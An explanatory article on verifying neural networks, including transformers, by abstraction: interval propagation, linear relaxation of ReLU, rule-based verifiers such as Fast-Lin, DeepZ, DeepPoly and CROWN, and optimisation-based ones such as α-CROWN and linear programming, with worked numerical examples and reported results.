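# Rule-based and optimisation-based abstraction for verifying neural networks, and their extension to transformers

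## What does it mean to verify a neural network by abstraction?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region. Testing cannot do this, because it checks inputs one at a time and a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many. Abstraction-based verifiers instead pass the whole region through the network. The exact set of outputs is usually too complicated to compute, so at each operation the verifier computes a simpler set that contains every possible value. If every member of the final set has the property, so does every output the network can produce from that region.

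Researchers first built such verifiers for image classifiers and small control networks, and later extended them to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Some verifiers choose the simpler set with a fixed formula, which is fast. Others search for the set that best proves the property being checked, which takes longer but usually proves more. Both kinds use the same few ideas, which are easiest to learn on small ordinary networks.

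### The robustness query

A property can be anything expressible as constraints on inputs and outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the advisory "clear of conflict" never appears when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course. Such specific properties can rarely be written for image and text classifiers because, as Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Most research therefore studies a generic property, local robustness, which requires that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer.

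To make this precise, take a classifier with output scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ and an input $x_0$ that it assigns to class $c$. The margin at any input $x$ is the score of class $c$ minus the highest other score:

$$h(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{i \neq c} f_i(x).$$

The robustness query asks whether $h(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in the ball $\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$ of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$. The norm determines which changes count as small. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each coordinate may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently; under $\ell_2$, the Euclidean distance is at most $\epsilon$; under $\ell_1$, the sizes of the coordinate changes add up to at most $\epsilon$. Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten 7 with one black pixel turned white, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The altered image is at distance 1 from the original in both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. But the $\ell_\infty$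 ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, for which no one would want the answer "7", while the $\ell_2$ ball allows large changes to only a few pixels.

### Why exact answers are expensive

The standard nonlinear operation in these networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps $z$ to $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network a linear function and the query a linear program, but $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ activation patterns.

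Katz and colleagues showed that a shortcut around this is unlikely to exist in general. Deciding whether any input satisfies given linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. (For robustness, the input in question is a counterexample.) Their proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three literals, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. Each variable $x$ becomes an input between 0 and 1, its negation becomes $1 - x$, and each clause becomes one ReLU neuron that computes

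$$y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This equals 1 if at least one of the literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. An assignment satisfies a formula with $n$ clauses exactly when the clause outputs add up to $n$.

The construction must also restrict each input to 0 or 1. The gadget in the paper's appendix also allows $x = 1/2$, but this can be fixed by using $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which equals the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$ and so is zero on $[0,1]$ only at the two ends. Subtracting the clause outputs from $n$ and adding one such penalty per variable gives a margin that is positive over the whole box exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The box is an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1/2, so a fast exact method for every robustness query would also solve 3-SAT fast.

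Worst cases need not be typical, and Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks. Exact answers were still slow to compute. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of a single input on a network with 300 neurons. The paper's abstraction-based method, CROWN, took about a minute on one processor core for networks of more than 10,000 neurons, but it only bounds the size of that perturbation, which is a weaker result than finding it exactly.

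### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query as true or false. Reluplex is both, while the methods that follow are sound but incomplete. Each computes a number $L$ with $L \le h(x)$ throughout the ball. If $L > 0$, the margin is positive throughout the ball, so the network is robust there. If $L \le 0$, no conclusion follows, because the true minimum of $h$ may lie anywhere above $L$. Failing to prove a property that holds is called a false alarm, and it always happens because the bounds are too loose. More precise methods compute tighter bounds and so raise fewer false alarms.

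Proofs of soundness usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust when its bit-level arithmetic is taken into account. An implementation of a verifier therefore has to track rounding error for its guarantee to cover the deployed program.

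### Interval propagation

The simplest abstraction stores only a lower and an upper limit for each value. If $x$ lies in $[l, u]$ and $y$ in $[l', u']$, then $x + y$ lies in $[l + l', u + u']$. Multiplying by a negative constant swaps the two limits. The product $xy$ lies between the smallest and the largest of the four corner products $ll'$, $lu'$, $ul'$ and $uu'$. ReLU never decreases, so it maps $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. Applying these rules in order from the input to the output gives sound limits on every score and takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

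The price is that intervals discard every relation between values. Take $x - x$ with $x$ in $[0, 1]$:

- $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $-x$ lies in $[-1, 0]$;
- so their sum lies in $[0 + (-1),\ 1 + 0] = [-1, 1]$, although the true answer is always 0.

Almost every value in a network depends on the same inputs, so this loss recurs at each layer and compounds. It can also make the final comparison of class scores inconclusive. Suppose two scores are $2 + s$ and $4 + s + t$, with $s$ and $t$ anywhere in $[-1, 1]$. Their intervals, $[1, 3]$ and $[2, 6]$, overlap, so comparing the bounds cannot prove that the second score is always higher. But the difference between the scores is $2 + t$, which is at least 1, because the shared $s$ cancels. Verifiers therefore generally fold the subtraction $f_c - f_i$ into the network's last layer and bound the difference directly for each rival class $i$.

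Two terms in this literature invite confusion. Albarghouthi calls each interval rule above an "abstract transformer", a phrase from abstract interpretation, the theory of program analysis that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977. It means a function from abstract sets to abstract sets, and it has nothing to do with the transformer architecture. (A verifier for transformers contains a great many abstract transformers.)

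"Abstraction" has another meaning, in which the verifier shrinks the network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a method that merges pairs of neurons, preferring pairs whose incoming weights differ least. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are sums of the old ones, and each incoming weight is the larger or the smaller of the two it replaces, whichever keeps the small network's output from falling below the original's. If the small network's output stays below a forbidden value, so does the original's. The two outputs can be far apart. In a worked example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 on an input where the merged network outputs 6. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines the two senses of abstraction by using interval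 bounds to cover the values of the neurons being merged. The verifiers that were extended to transformers using linear bounds keep the network unchanged and enlarge only the sets of values.

### Linear relaxation of a ReLU

Bounding values with linear functions instead of constants preserves much of the information that intervals lose. A linear relaxation of a nonlinear operation is a pair of linear functions that bound it from below and above over a known range of inputs. In an ordinary network, only the activation functions need relaxing, because additions and multiplications by fixed weights are already linear.

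Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ in $[l, u]$ and output $y = \max(0, z)$. If $l \ge 0$, the output is simply $z$; if $u \le 0$, it is 0. Both cases are exact. The trouble comes from neurons with $l < 0 < u$, which the literature calls unstable. For these, the best upper line is the chord from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$:

$$y \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

The line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the input interval is a sound upper bound because ReLU is convex, and a convex function never rises above its chord. This line is also the lowest linear upper bound, since any other must be at least as high at both ends of the interval.

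For the lower side, consider a line through the origin, $y = \alpha z$. When $z \ge 0$, the inequality $\alpha z \le z$ holds for any $\alpha \le 1$. When $z < 0$, the inequality $\alpha z \le 0$ holds for any $\alpha \ge 0$. So every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower bound,

$$\alpha z \le \max(0, z), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and any slope outside that range fails on one side of the origin. No member of this family beats the others everywhere. The line $y = 0$ is exact for negative inputs and poor for large positive ones; $y = z$ is the reverse; the lines in between are exact only at the origin.

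One could keep both $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$ as constraints. Together with the chord, they enclose a triangle, the tightest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over $[l, u]$. But bounding a value under many such constraints requires solving a linear program. The faster procedure described next uses only one lower line per neuron, so that line has to be chosen.

### Backward bound propagation

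Bound propagation combines the relaxations of individual neurons into a single bound on the margin that is linear in the network's input. CROWN and most of its successors propagate backward from the output.

1. Write the margin (for one rival class) as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. This is exact.
2. Replace each ReLU output $y_j$ with a line in its input $z_j$. If the coefficient of $y_j$ is positive, use the lower line; if it is negative, use the upper line, because a negative coefficient turns an upper bound on $y_j$ into a lower bound on the term.
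3. Replace each $z_j$ with its definition, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and collect the terms. This is exact again.
4. Repeat the two replacements until only the input $x$ remains.

For a single neuron the sign rule reads as follows. If $y_j$ has coefficient $A$, and its lower and upper lines have slopes $\underline{a}$ and $\overline{a}$ and intercepts $\underline{b}$ and $\overline{b}$, then

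$$A\,y_j \;\ge\; \begin{cases} A\,(\underline{a}\, z_j + \underline{b}) & \text{if } A \ge 0, \\ A\,(\overline{a}\, z_j + \overline{b}) & \text{if } A < 0. \end{cases}$$

An upper bound on the margin comes from the same steps with the two cases swapped.

What remains is a linear function, $h(x) \ge a \cdot x + k$, valid throughout the ball. Its minimum there has a closed form, which follows from Hölder's inequality:

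$$L = a \cdot x_0 - \epsilon\,\|a\|_q + k, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the worst input has every coordinate shifted by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient, so the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In an $\ell_1$ ball, the worst input has only one coordinate shifted, by the full $\epsilon$, and it is the one whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. For $a = (3, -4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is 0.7 under $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 under $\ell_2$ and 0.4 under $\ell_1$.

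The lines in step 2 depend on lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden value, called intermediate bounds. The verifier usually computes them layer by layer, starting with the earliest, by treating each hidden value as the output and running the same backward procedure. Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as $O(m^2 n^3)$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, which is polynomial, whereas exact search takes exponential time. Loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in later layers because they widen the gap between the chord and the ReLU. At $z = 0$ this gap is $-ul/(u - l)$, so it is twice as large for the range $[-2, 2]$ as for $[-1, 1]$.

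### The free slope

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how much the choice of $\alpha$ can matter. Let its margin be

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + 0.6, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The true minimum is 0.1, at $x = 0$, so the network is robust on this range. Interval propagation puts the first ReLU in $[0, 1]$ and the second in $[0, 2]$, which gives $h$ a range of $[-0.4, 1.6]$. This range includes negative values, so the analysis raises a false alarm.

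Backward propagation does better, if the slope is right. The second neuron's input never goes below 0, so its output is exactly $x + 1$. The first neuron is unstable, and its coefficient is positive, so the lower line $\alpha x$ takes its place. Collecting terms gives

$$h(x) \ge \alpha x - 0.5(x + 1) + 0.6 = (\alpha - 0.5)\,x + 0.1,$$

and the minimum over the range is $L = 0.1 - |\alpha - 0.5|$. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ this is −0.4, no improvement on intervals. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the terms in $x$ cancel and $L = 0.1$, the exact minimum. (The upper bound involves no choice. The chord gives 0.6, which is also exact, against 1.6 from intervals.)

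The best relaxation of a neuron depends on how the rest of the network uses its output. If the second neuron's output weight changes from −0.5 to −0.2, the best slope for the first neuron changes from 0.5 to 0.2, although the first neuron's input range is still $[-1, 1]$.

The two approaches differ only in how they choose $\alpha$, and everything else in the propagation can be identical. A rule-based method computes $\alpha$ from the neuron's own $l$ and $u$, for example by keeping the area between the line and the ReLU small. An optimisation-based method searches over all the slopes for values that raise $L$, typically by following its gradient. The labels come from *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which presents both versions of its transformer verifier. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020)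 adds an optimiser to the backward procedure that CROWN uses. Every slope between 0 and 1 yields a true bound, so a search that stops early or goes astray can lose precision but not soundness.

The same scheme covers other operations if sound linear bounds are available for them. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to sine activations and to the multiplication of two uncertain values in transformers' attention layers.

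### The certified radius

A query at a fixed $\epsilon$ returns only "proved" or "not proved", which is a coarse way to compare verifiers. Researchers more often report the certified radius, the largest $\epsilon$ for which a verifier proves that the prediction cannot change. A sound verifier's certified radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction, so a larger radius on the same input means a more precise verifier.

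Verifiers find this radius by binary search, because the intermediate bounds and the relaxations that depend on them change with $\epsilon$, which rules out a direct formula. Liu and colleagues start at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and double it until a proof fails, then repeatedly halve the gap between the largest $\epsilon$ that was verified and the smallest that failed. Each trial recomputes all the bounds, so finding one certified radius takes many verification runs, and for an optimisation-based method each run is itself a search.

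On the small network above, centred at $x_0 = 0$, a verifier that fixes $\alpha$ at 0 or 1 obtains $L = 0.1 - 0.5\epsilon$ for radii up to 1. The doubling step succeeds at 0.16 and fails at 0.32, and bisection then converges to 0.2. Choosing the best slope $\alpha$ at each radius certifies every radius up to 1.4. Beyond $\epsilon = 1$ the second neuron also becomes unstable, and its chord, which no choice of $\alpha$ can lower, reduces $L$ to zero at 1.4. The network's true margin is at least 0.1 for every real $x$, so no perturbation changes its prediction.

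## How does a rule-based method choose its bounds?

For an unstable ReLU, the main published rules all use the chord as the upper line. They differ in how they compute the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line from $l$ and $u$, but $\alpha$ is always 0, 1 or the slope of the chord.

A small network is enough to compare them. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5x + 0.5) + 0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) - 0.75, \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

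and read $f$ as a margin, so that a positive lower bound proves robustness. The quantity $1 - x$ never goes below 0 on this range, so that neuron is always active and $f$ simplifies to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5x + 0.5) - 0.75x$. The remaining neuron has input $z = 1.5x + 0.5$, which runs from −1 to 2, so it is unstable. The true minimum of $f$ is 0.25, at $x = -1/3$, where $z = 0$. Replacing the unstable ReLU with $\alpha z$ gives

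$$f(x) \ge (1.5\alpha - 0.75)\,x + 0.5\alpha, \qquad L = 0.5\alpha - |1.5\alpha - 0.75|.$$

Interval propagation, for comparison, gives a lower bound of −0.75.

### Parallel lines: Fast-Lin

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. Their method, Fast-Lin, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

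$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

They chose this slope for speed. Backward propagation normally carries two sets of coefficients, one for the upper bound on a value and one for the lower bound, because the sign rule gives opposite lines in the two cases. If the lines are parallel, the two sets of coefficients are the same and only the constants differ. A single chain of matrix products then gives both bounds for every value in a layer.

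In the example, the slope is $2/3$ and the bound is $f(x) \ge 0.25x + 1/3$, which has a minimum of $1/12$. This is only a third of the true minimum, but it is positive, so Fast-Lin proves the property.

Weng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure differently, starting from the dual of a linear program. The dual is a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound, and Wong and Kolter picked one convenient solution.

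### Zonotopes: DeepZ

The same slope also comes out of a method that never propagates backward. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced, represents the values in a network by a zonotope. Each value is a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1:

$$\hat v = c_0 + c_1 e_1 + \dots + c_p e_p.$$

Different values can share noise symbols, which preserves relations that intervals lose. If $x = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$, then $x - x$ is exactly 0, where intervals gave $[-1, 1]$. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights act directly on the coefficients and lose no precision.

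An unstable ReLU does lose something. DeepZ multiplies the input's expression by a slope $\alpha$, adds a constant, and adds one new noise symbol to cover the error. The new symbol can only move the result up or down by a fixed amount, so the upper and lower lines have to be parallel. In the plane of input against output they enclose a parallelogram, whose area is

$$(1-\alpha)\,u\,(u-l) \ \text{ for } \alpha \le \tfrac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \alpha\,|l|\,(u-l) \ \text{ for } \alpha \ge \tfrac{u}{u-l}.$$

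The left expression falls as $\alpha$ grows and the right one rises, so the smallest parallelogram has $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which is Fast-Lin's slope. Its area is $u|l|$. The output becomes

$$\hat y = \frac{u}{u-l}\,\hat z + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{u|l|}{2(u-l)}.$$

In the example, set $x = e_1$. The unstable neuron's input is $0.5 + 1.5e_1$, and its output becomes $2/3 + e_1 + e_2/3$. Subtracting $0.75e_1$ leaves $f = 2/3 + e_1/4 + e_2/3$, whose minimum is $2/3 - 1/4 - 1/3 = 1/12$, the same as Fast-Lin's. (Researchers later adapted zonotopes to the attention layers of transformers too.)

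### The area rule: CROWN and DeepPoly

If the lines need not be parallel, the lower slope can be any number from 0 to 1. DeepPoly, the verifier in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), and CROWN both pick the slope that minimises the area between the two lines.

The area has three parts. Between the chord and the ReLU's graph lies a triangle of area $u|l|/2$, whatever the slope. To the left of the origin, the line $\alpha z$ falls below the graph and encloses a triangle of area $\alpha l^2/2$. To the right, it encloses one of area $(1-\alpha)u^2/2$. In total,

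$$A(\alpha) = \tfrac12\left(u|l| + \alpha\, l^2 + (1-\alpha)\,u^2\right).$$

This is linear in $\alpha$, so its minimum is always at one of the two ends:

$$A(0) = \frac{u^2 + u|l|}{2}, \qquad A(1) = \frac{l^2 + u|l|}{2}.$$

The rule is therefore to take $\alpha = 1$ when $u > |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ when $u < |l|$, which makes the line exact on the longer side of the range. When $u = |l|$, every slope gives the same area; CROWN then takes 1 and DeepPoly takes 0. Fast-Lin's slope gives an area of $u|l|$, which is never smaller than the area this rule gives and is nearly twice as large when one side of the range is much longer than the other.

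The area between a function and its bound, divided by the width of the input range, is the mean gap between them. The area rule therefore minimises the lower line's mean gap, if all inputs in $[l, u]$ count equally.

Singh and colleagues show that backward propagation cannot keep both $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$ because the number of bounds would grow too quickly. If a value in the next layer is a sum of $p$ ReLU outputs with positive weights, and each output has two lower bounds, substituting them produces $2^p$ lower bounds on the sum. The number keeps growing with each layer. DeepPoly therefore stores exactly one lower and one upper linear bound for each value, along with the value's numerical limits.

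### A false alarm from the smallest area

In the example $u = 2$ exceeds $|l| = 1$, so the area rule gives $\alpha = 1$. The bound is then $f(x) \ge 0.75x + 0.5$, which falls to −0.25 at $x = -1$. This is a false alarm, and a rule with a larger area avoids it:

| Lower slope | Rule | Enclosed area | Lower bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CROWN, DeepPoly | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 2/3 | Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 2 | 0.083 |
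| 0 | neither, on this range | 3 | −0.75 |

The area includes the gap at every point in the range, but the bound on $f$ depends only on the gap at the input where the linear bound is lowest. With $\alpha = 1$, that input is $x = -1$, where the ReLU outputs 0 and its lower line gives −1, the widest gap in the range. The true value of $f$ there is 0.75, so this input is not at risk of violating the property being verified. The true minimum of $f$ occurs at $z = 0$, where the line $\alpha z$ is exact for every slope.

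As in the earlier two-neuron example, the best slope (here 0.5) depends on the rest of the network, which no formula in $l$ and $u$ alone can take into account.

The area rule can do worse than plain intervals. Without the two terms in 0.75, $f$ is a ReLU, which is never negative. Intervals give the exact lower bound, 0, but the rule still takes $\alpha = 1$ and gives −1. Similarly, when DeepPoly uses $\alpha = 1$, it records $l$ instead of 0 as the ReLU output's lower limit, because its numerical limits must include every value its linear bounds allow. At least at the final output, a verifier can also run interval propagation and keep the higher of the two lower bounds, since both are sound.

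A better formula would not remove the problem in general. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified $\ell_1$ radius within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true one on every ReLU network with $n$ neurons (a factor of about 9 for 10,000 neurons). Their proof encodes the set-cover problem (choose the fewest sets that together contain every element) as a network, so that the distance to the nearest counterexample corresponds to the number of sets chosen. This is a worst-case result, and it also applies to polynomial-time optimisers.

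### Precision in the original papers

The area rule usually did better than parallel lines on the image classifiers of 2018, despite examples like the one above. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on the same 100 test images and randomly chosen rival classes. On a four-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits) with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, or 21%. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), it rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, or 26%.

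DeepZ and Fast-Lin are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks, as expected from their identical lines. DeepPoly was more precise than both on every benchmark that Singh and colleagues ran.

All these radii were still far from the exact ones. Weng and colleagues could compute exact radii with Reluplex only on toy networks with 20 neurons per layer. There the exact $\ell_\infty$ radius averaged 0.078 with two layers and 0.068 with three, while Fast-Lin gave 0.031 and 0.023. A much slower linear-programming method reached only 0.032 and 0.025, so most of the gap on these networks did not come from the choice of lower line. The choice mattered more under $\ell_2$, where linear programming improved the two-layer radius from 0.63 to 0.92.

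For larger networks, the only available comparison was the smallest perturbation that an attack could find, which is an upper limit on the true radius. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, this perturbation was about 4 times Fast-Lin's radius with two layers, 7 times with three and 16 times with four. Part of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations. But on the toy networks the attack came within about 20% of the exact radius, so looser bounds in deeper networks probably explain most of the gap.

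How the network was trained matters at least as much as the rule. On a three-layer MNIST network, adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) raised Fast-Lin's average radius from 0.022 to 0.173. DeepZ's best results also come from networks trained with abstract interpretation to make them provable. On one such network with 88,500 hidden units, Singh and colleagues proved 97% of the robustness properties at $\epsilon = 0.1$, in 133 seconds on average. On a smaller network of the same kind, the share of properties proved fell from 97% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ to 37% at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

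### Cost

A rule adds almost no computation to bound propagation, since evaluating it takes only a few arithmetic operations per neuron. Most of the computation goes into the intermediate bounds. Bounding one value takes $O(n^2 m)$ operations, and a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons has $mn$ values to bound, so CROWN takes $O(m^2 n^3)$ operations in total. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

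In 2018, Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, using one processor core. Linear programming took 20.8 seconds and gave a radius 10% larger. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin on the large networks above, which is roughly the increase expected from carrying two sets of coefficients instead of one.

DeepZ processes each ReLU in time proportional to the number of noise symbols, and each unstable ReLU adds another symbol. Larger perturbations make more neurons unstable, so the analysis slows down as $\epsilon$ grows. On the smaller of the two provable networks, it takes 5 seconds at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 17 seconds at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

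A graphics processor can bound all the values in a layer at once, as a batch of matrix products, because they do not depend on one another. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. It is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, though notably not on adversarially trained ones. If this is still too slow, DeepPoly can stop a backward pass at an intermediate layer and use the numerical bounds stored there, which loses some precision.

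The rule does not depend on the property being verified. This causes false alarms, but it also saves further computation, because the hidden layers' relaxations are the same for every property over a given input region. DeepPoly computes them once and then runs one short check per rival class, so a ten-class problem needs nine extra backward passes and no new intermediate bounds.

DeepPoly and DeepZ replace each coefficient with a small interval and round its ends outward, so that their guarantees remain sound under floating-point arithmetic. Fast-Lin does not do this, and Singh and colleagues note that it is unsound in that setting.

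### Rules for other activations, by hand and by machine

Every new activation function needs its own rule. Sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so when the input range lies on one side of zero, a chord and a tangent bound the curve. When the range contains zero, CROWN draws its upper line through the left end of the curve and uses binary search to find where that line is tangent to the curve. DeepPoly avoids the search by drawing the upper line through the right end, with the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends.

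For tanh on $[-1, 1]$, CROWN's upper line is never more than 0.11 above the curve, while DeepPoly's is 0.68 above it at the left end. DeepPoly's line has the advantage that it never exceeds the largest value of tanh on this range.

Deriving such rules takes expertise, and a mistake makes the verifier unsound. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, use a language model to draft the rules and a solver to check them:

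1. The model writes several candidate rules in ConstraintFlow, a small language for specifying such bounds.
2. A static checker looks for malformed code, and a second model repairs what it can.
3. The solver either proves a candidate sound for all possible input ranges or returns a counterexample.
4. If no candidate is sound, a cost function scores how badly each one fails. The best of them goes into the next prompt together with its counterexample.

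Gu and colleagues work through HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. They report that nobody had published a DeepPoly rule for it that is sound on every range. The two corners make this difficult. If the range contains only the lower corner, the function is convex there and the chord is an upper bound, as with ReLU. If the range contains only the upper corner, the chord is a lower bound. If it contains both, the chord crosses the function and is neither.

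Gu and colleagues report that the synthesised rules match handcrafted ones on common operations and are also precise on operations that had no published rule. But the cost function measures only soundness, so any sound rule, even a loose one, scores zero and ends the search. Even a tight synthesised rule is still a fixed formula that does not depend on the property, so it can raise false alarms, as the area rule can.

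## How does an optimisation-based method choose its bounds, and how much can it gain?

Backward propagation can use only one lower line per unstable ReLU, so a rule-based method has to choose one. A linear program can keep both natural lower bounds, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$, so it needs no rule for the slope. It is much slower, but researchers use it as the benchmark for the precision of faster optimisers.

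### Linear programming

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. To verify a ReLU network, the verifier creates one variable for each neuron's input and another for its output. It writes the weights of each layer as equations and each unstable ReLU as the three inequalities of its triangle, then uses a solver to find the smallest margin. Every computation the network can perform satisfies these constraints, so a positive minimum proves the property.

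The example $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5x + 0.5) - 0.75x$ on $[-1, 1]$ becomes

$$\min\; y - 0.75x \quad \text{subject to} \quad z = 1.5x + 0.5,\;\; y \ge 0,\;\; y \ge z,\;\; y \le \tfrac23(z + 1),\;\; -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Since $y$ has a positive coefficient, the solver puts it on the lower edge of the triangle, which is the ReLU itself. The minimum is 0.25, at $x = -1/3$. This is the exact answer, which none of the fixed rules gave.

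The triangles depend on the intermediate bounds, so the most precise version also solves linear programs to find the bounds of every hidden neuron. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 programs per image, so at about ten seconds per program, ten images take 11 days on one machine.

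### Gradient ascent on the slopes

Xu and colleagues get most of this precision without a solver. Their method, now usually called α-CROWN, keeps CROWN's backward propagation but makes the slopes adjustable. The result of a propagation is then a function $L(\alpha)$ of all the slopes. This function consists of matrix products, sums and a norm, so software for training neural networks can compute its gradient, which the method uses to search for better slopes.

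1. Set every slope by a rule.
2. Propagate the bounds and compute $L$. If $L > 0$, stop, because the property is proved.
3. Compute how $L$ changes with each slope, and move each slope a small step in the direction that raises $L$.
4. Move any slope that has left $[0, 1]$ back to the nearer end, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is the "projection" in projected gradient ascent. It keeps every lower line sound, so the value of $L$ at every iteration is a valid bound.

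In the running example there is one slope, and

$$L(\alpha) = 0.5\alpha - |1.5\alpha - 0.75|.$$

The area rule starts the search at $\alpha = 1$. For any slope above 0.5, $L = 0.75 - \alpha$, so the gradient is −1 and a step size of 0.2 lowers $\alpha$ by 0.2 each time:

| Steps taken | $\alpha$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

After two steps the bound is positive, so the false alarm is replaced by a proof. The best slope, 0.5, gives $L = 0.25$, which is exact, but a search with this fixed step never reaches it. The third step goes to $\alpha = 0.4$, where $L$ falls to 0.05 and the gradient becomes +2, and the fourth returns to 0.8. Optimisers therefore shrink the step over time or keep the best value found. Any positive bound is enough for a proof, even if it is not the best one.

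If a linear-programming solver approaches the minimum from above, stopping it early leaves a value that is too high to be a sound lower bound. Salman and colleagues note that solving the dual problem avoids this, because every feasible dual solution gives a valid bound.

### Fastened CROWN and its measured gains

Tuning the lines slightly predates α-CROWN. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) observed that CROWN uses the same relaxation of an early neuron when it bounds every later one, though it doesn't have to. Each bound is valid by itself, so each hidden value can have its own slopes, chosen to make its limits as tight as possible.

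For a ReLU, the method adjusts the slope of the lower bounding line. For sigmoid and tanh, it adjusts the point where a bounding line touches the curve, and both the upper and lower lines may be adjustable. Lyu and colleagues proved that optimising these settings is generally a non-convex problem for networks with more than two layers, where slopes from different layers multiply one another, so gradient steps can end at a setting that is only locally best.

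On small MNIST networks, they compared CROWN, Fastened CROWN, and a linear program with several lines per neuron. The table gives average certified $\ell_\infty$ radii and the times for one image on one processor.

| Network | CROWN | Fastened CROWN | Linear program | Time, Fastened CROWN | Time, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 layers of 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
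| ReLU, 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0177 | 13 s | 1,319 s |

On the ReLU networks, tuning recovers most of the linear program's advantage in a fraction of the time. On the sigmoid network, tuning does better than the linear program, probably because the linear program had at most three fixed lines on each side of the curve, while the tuned line could touch the curve at any point in a continuous range.

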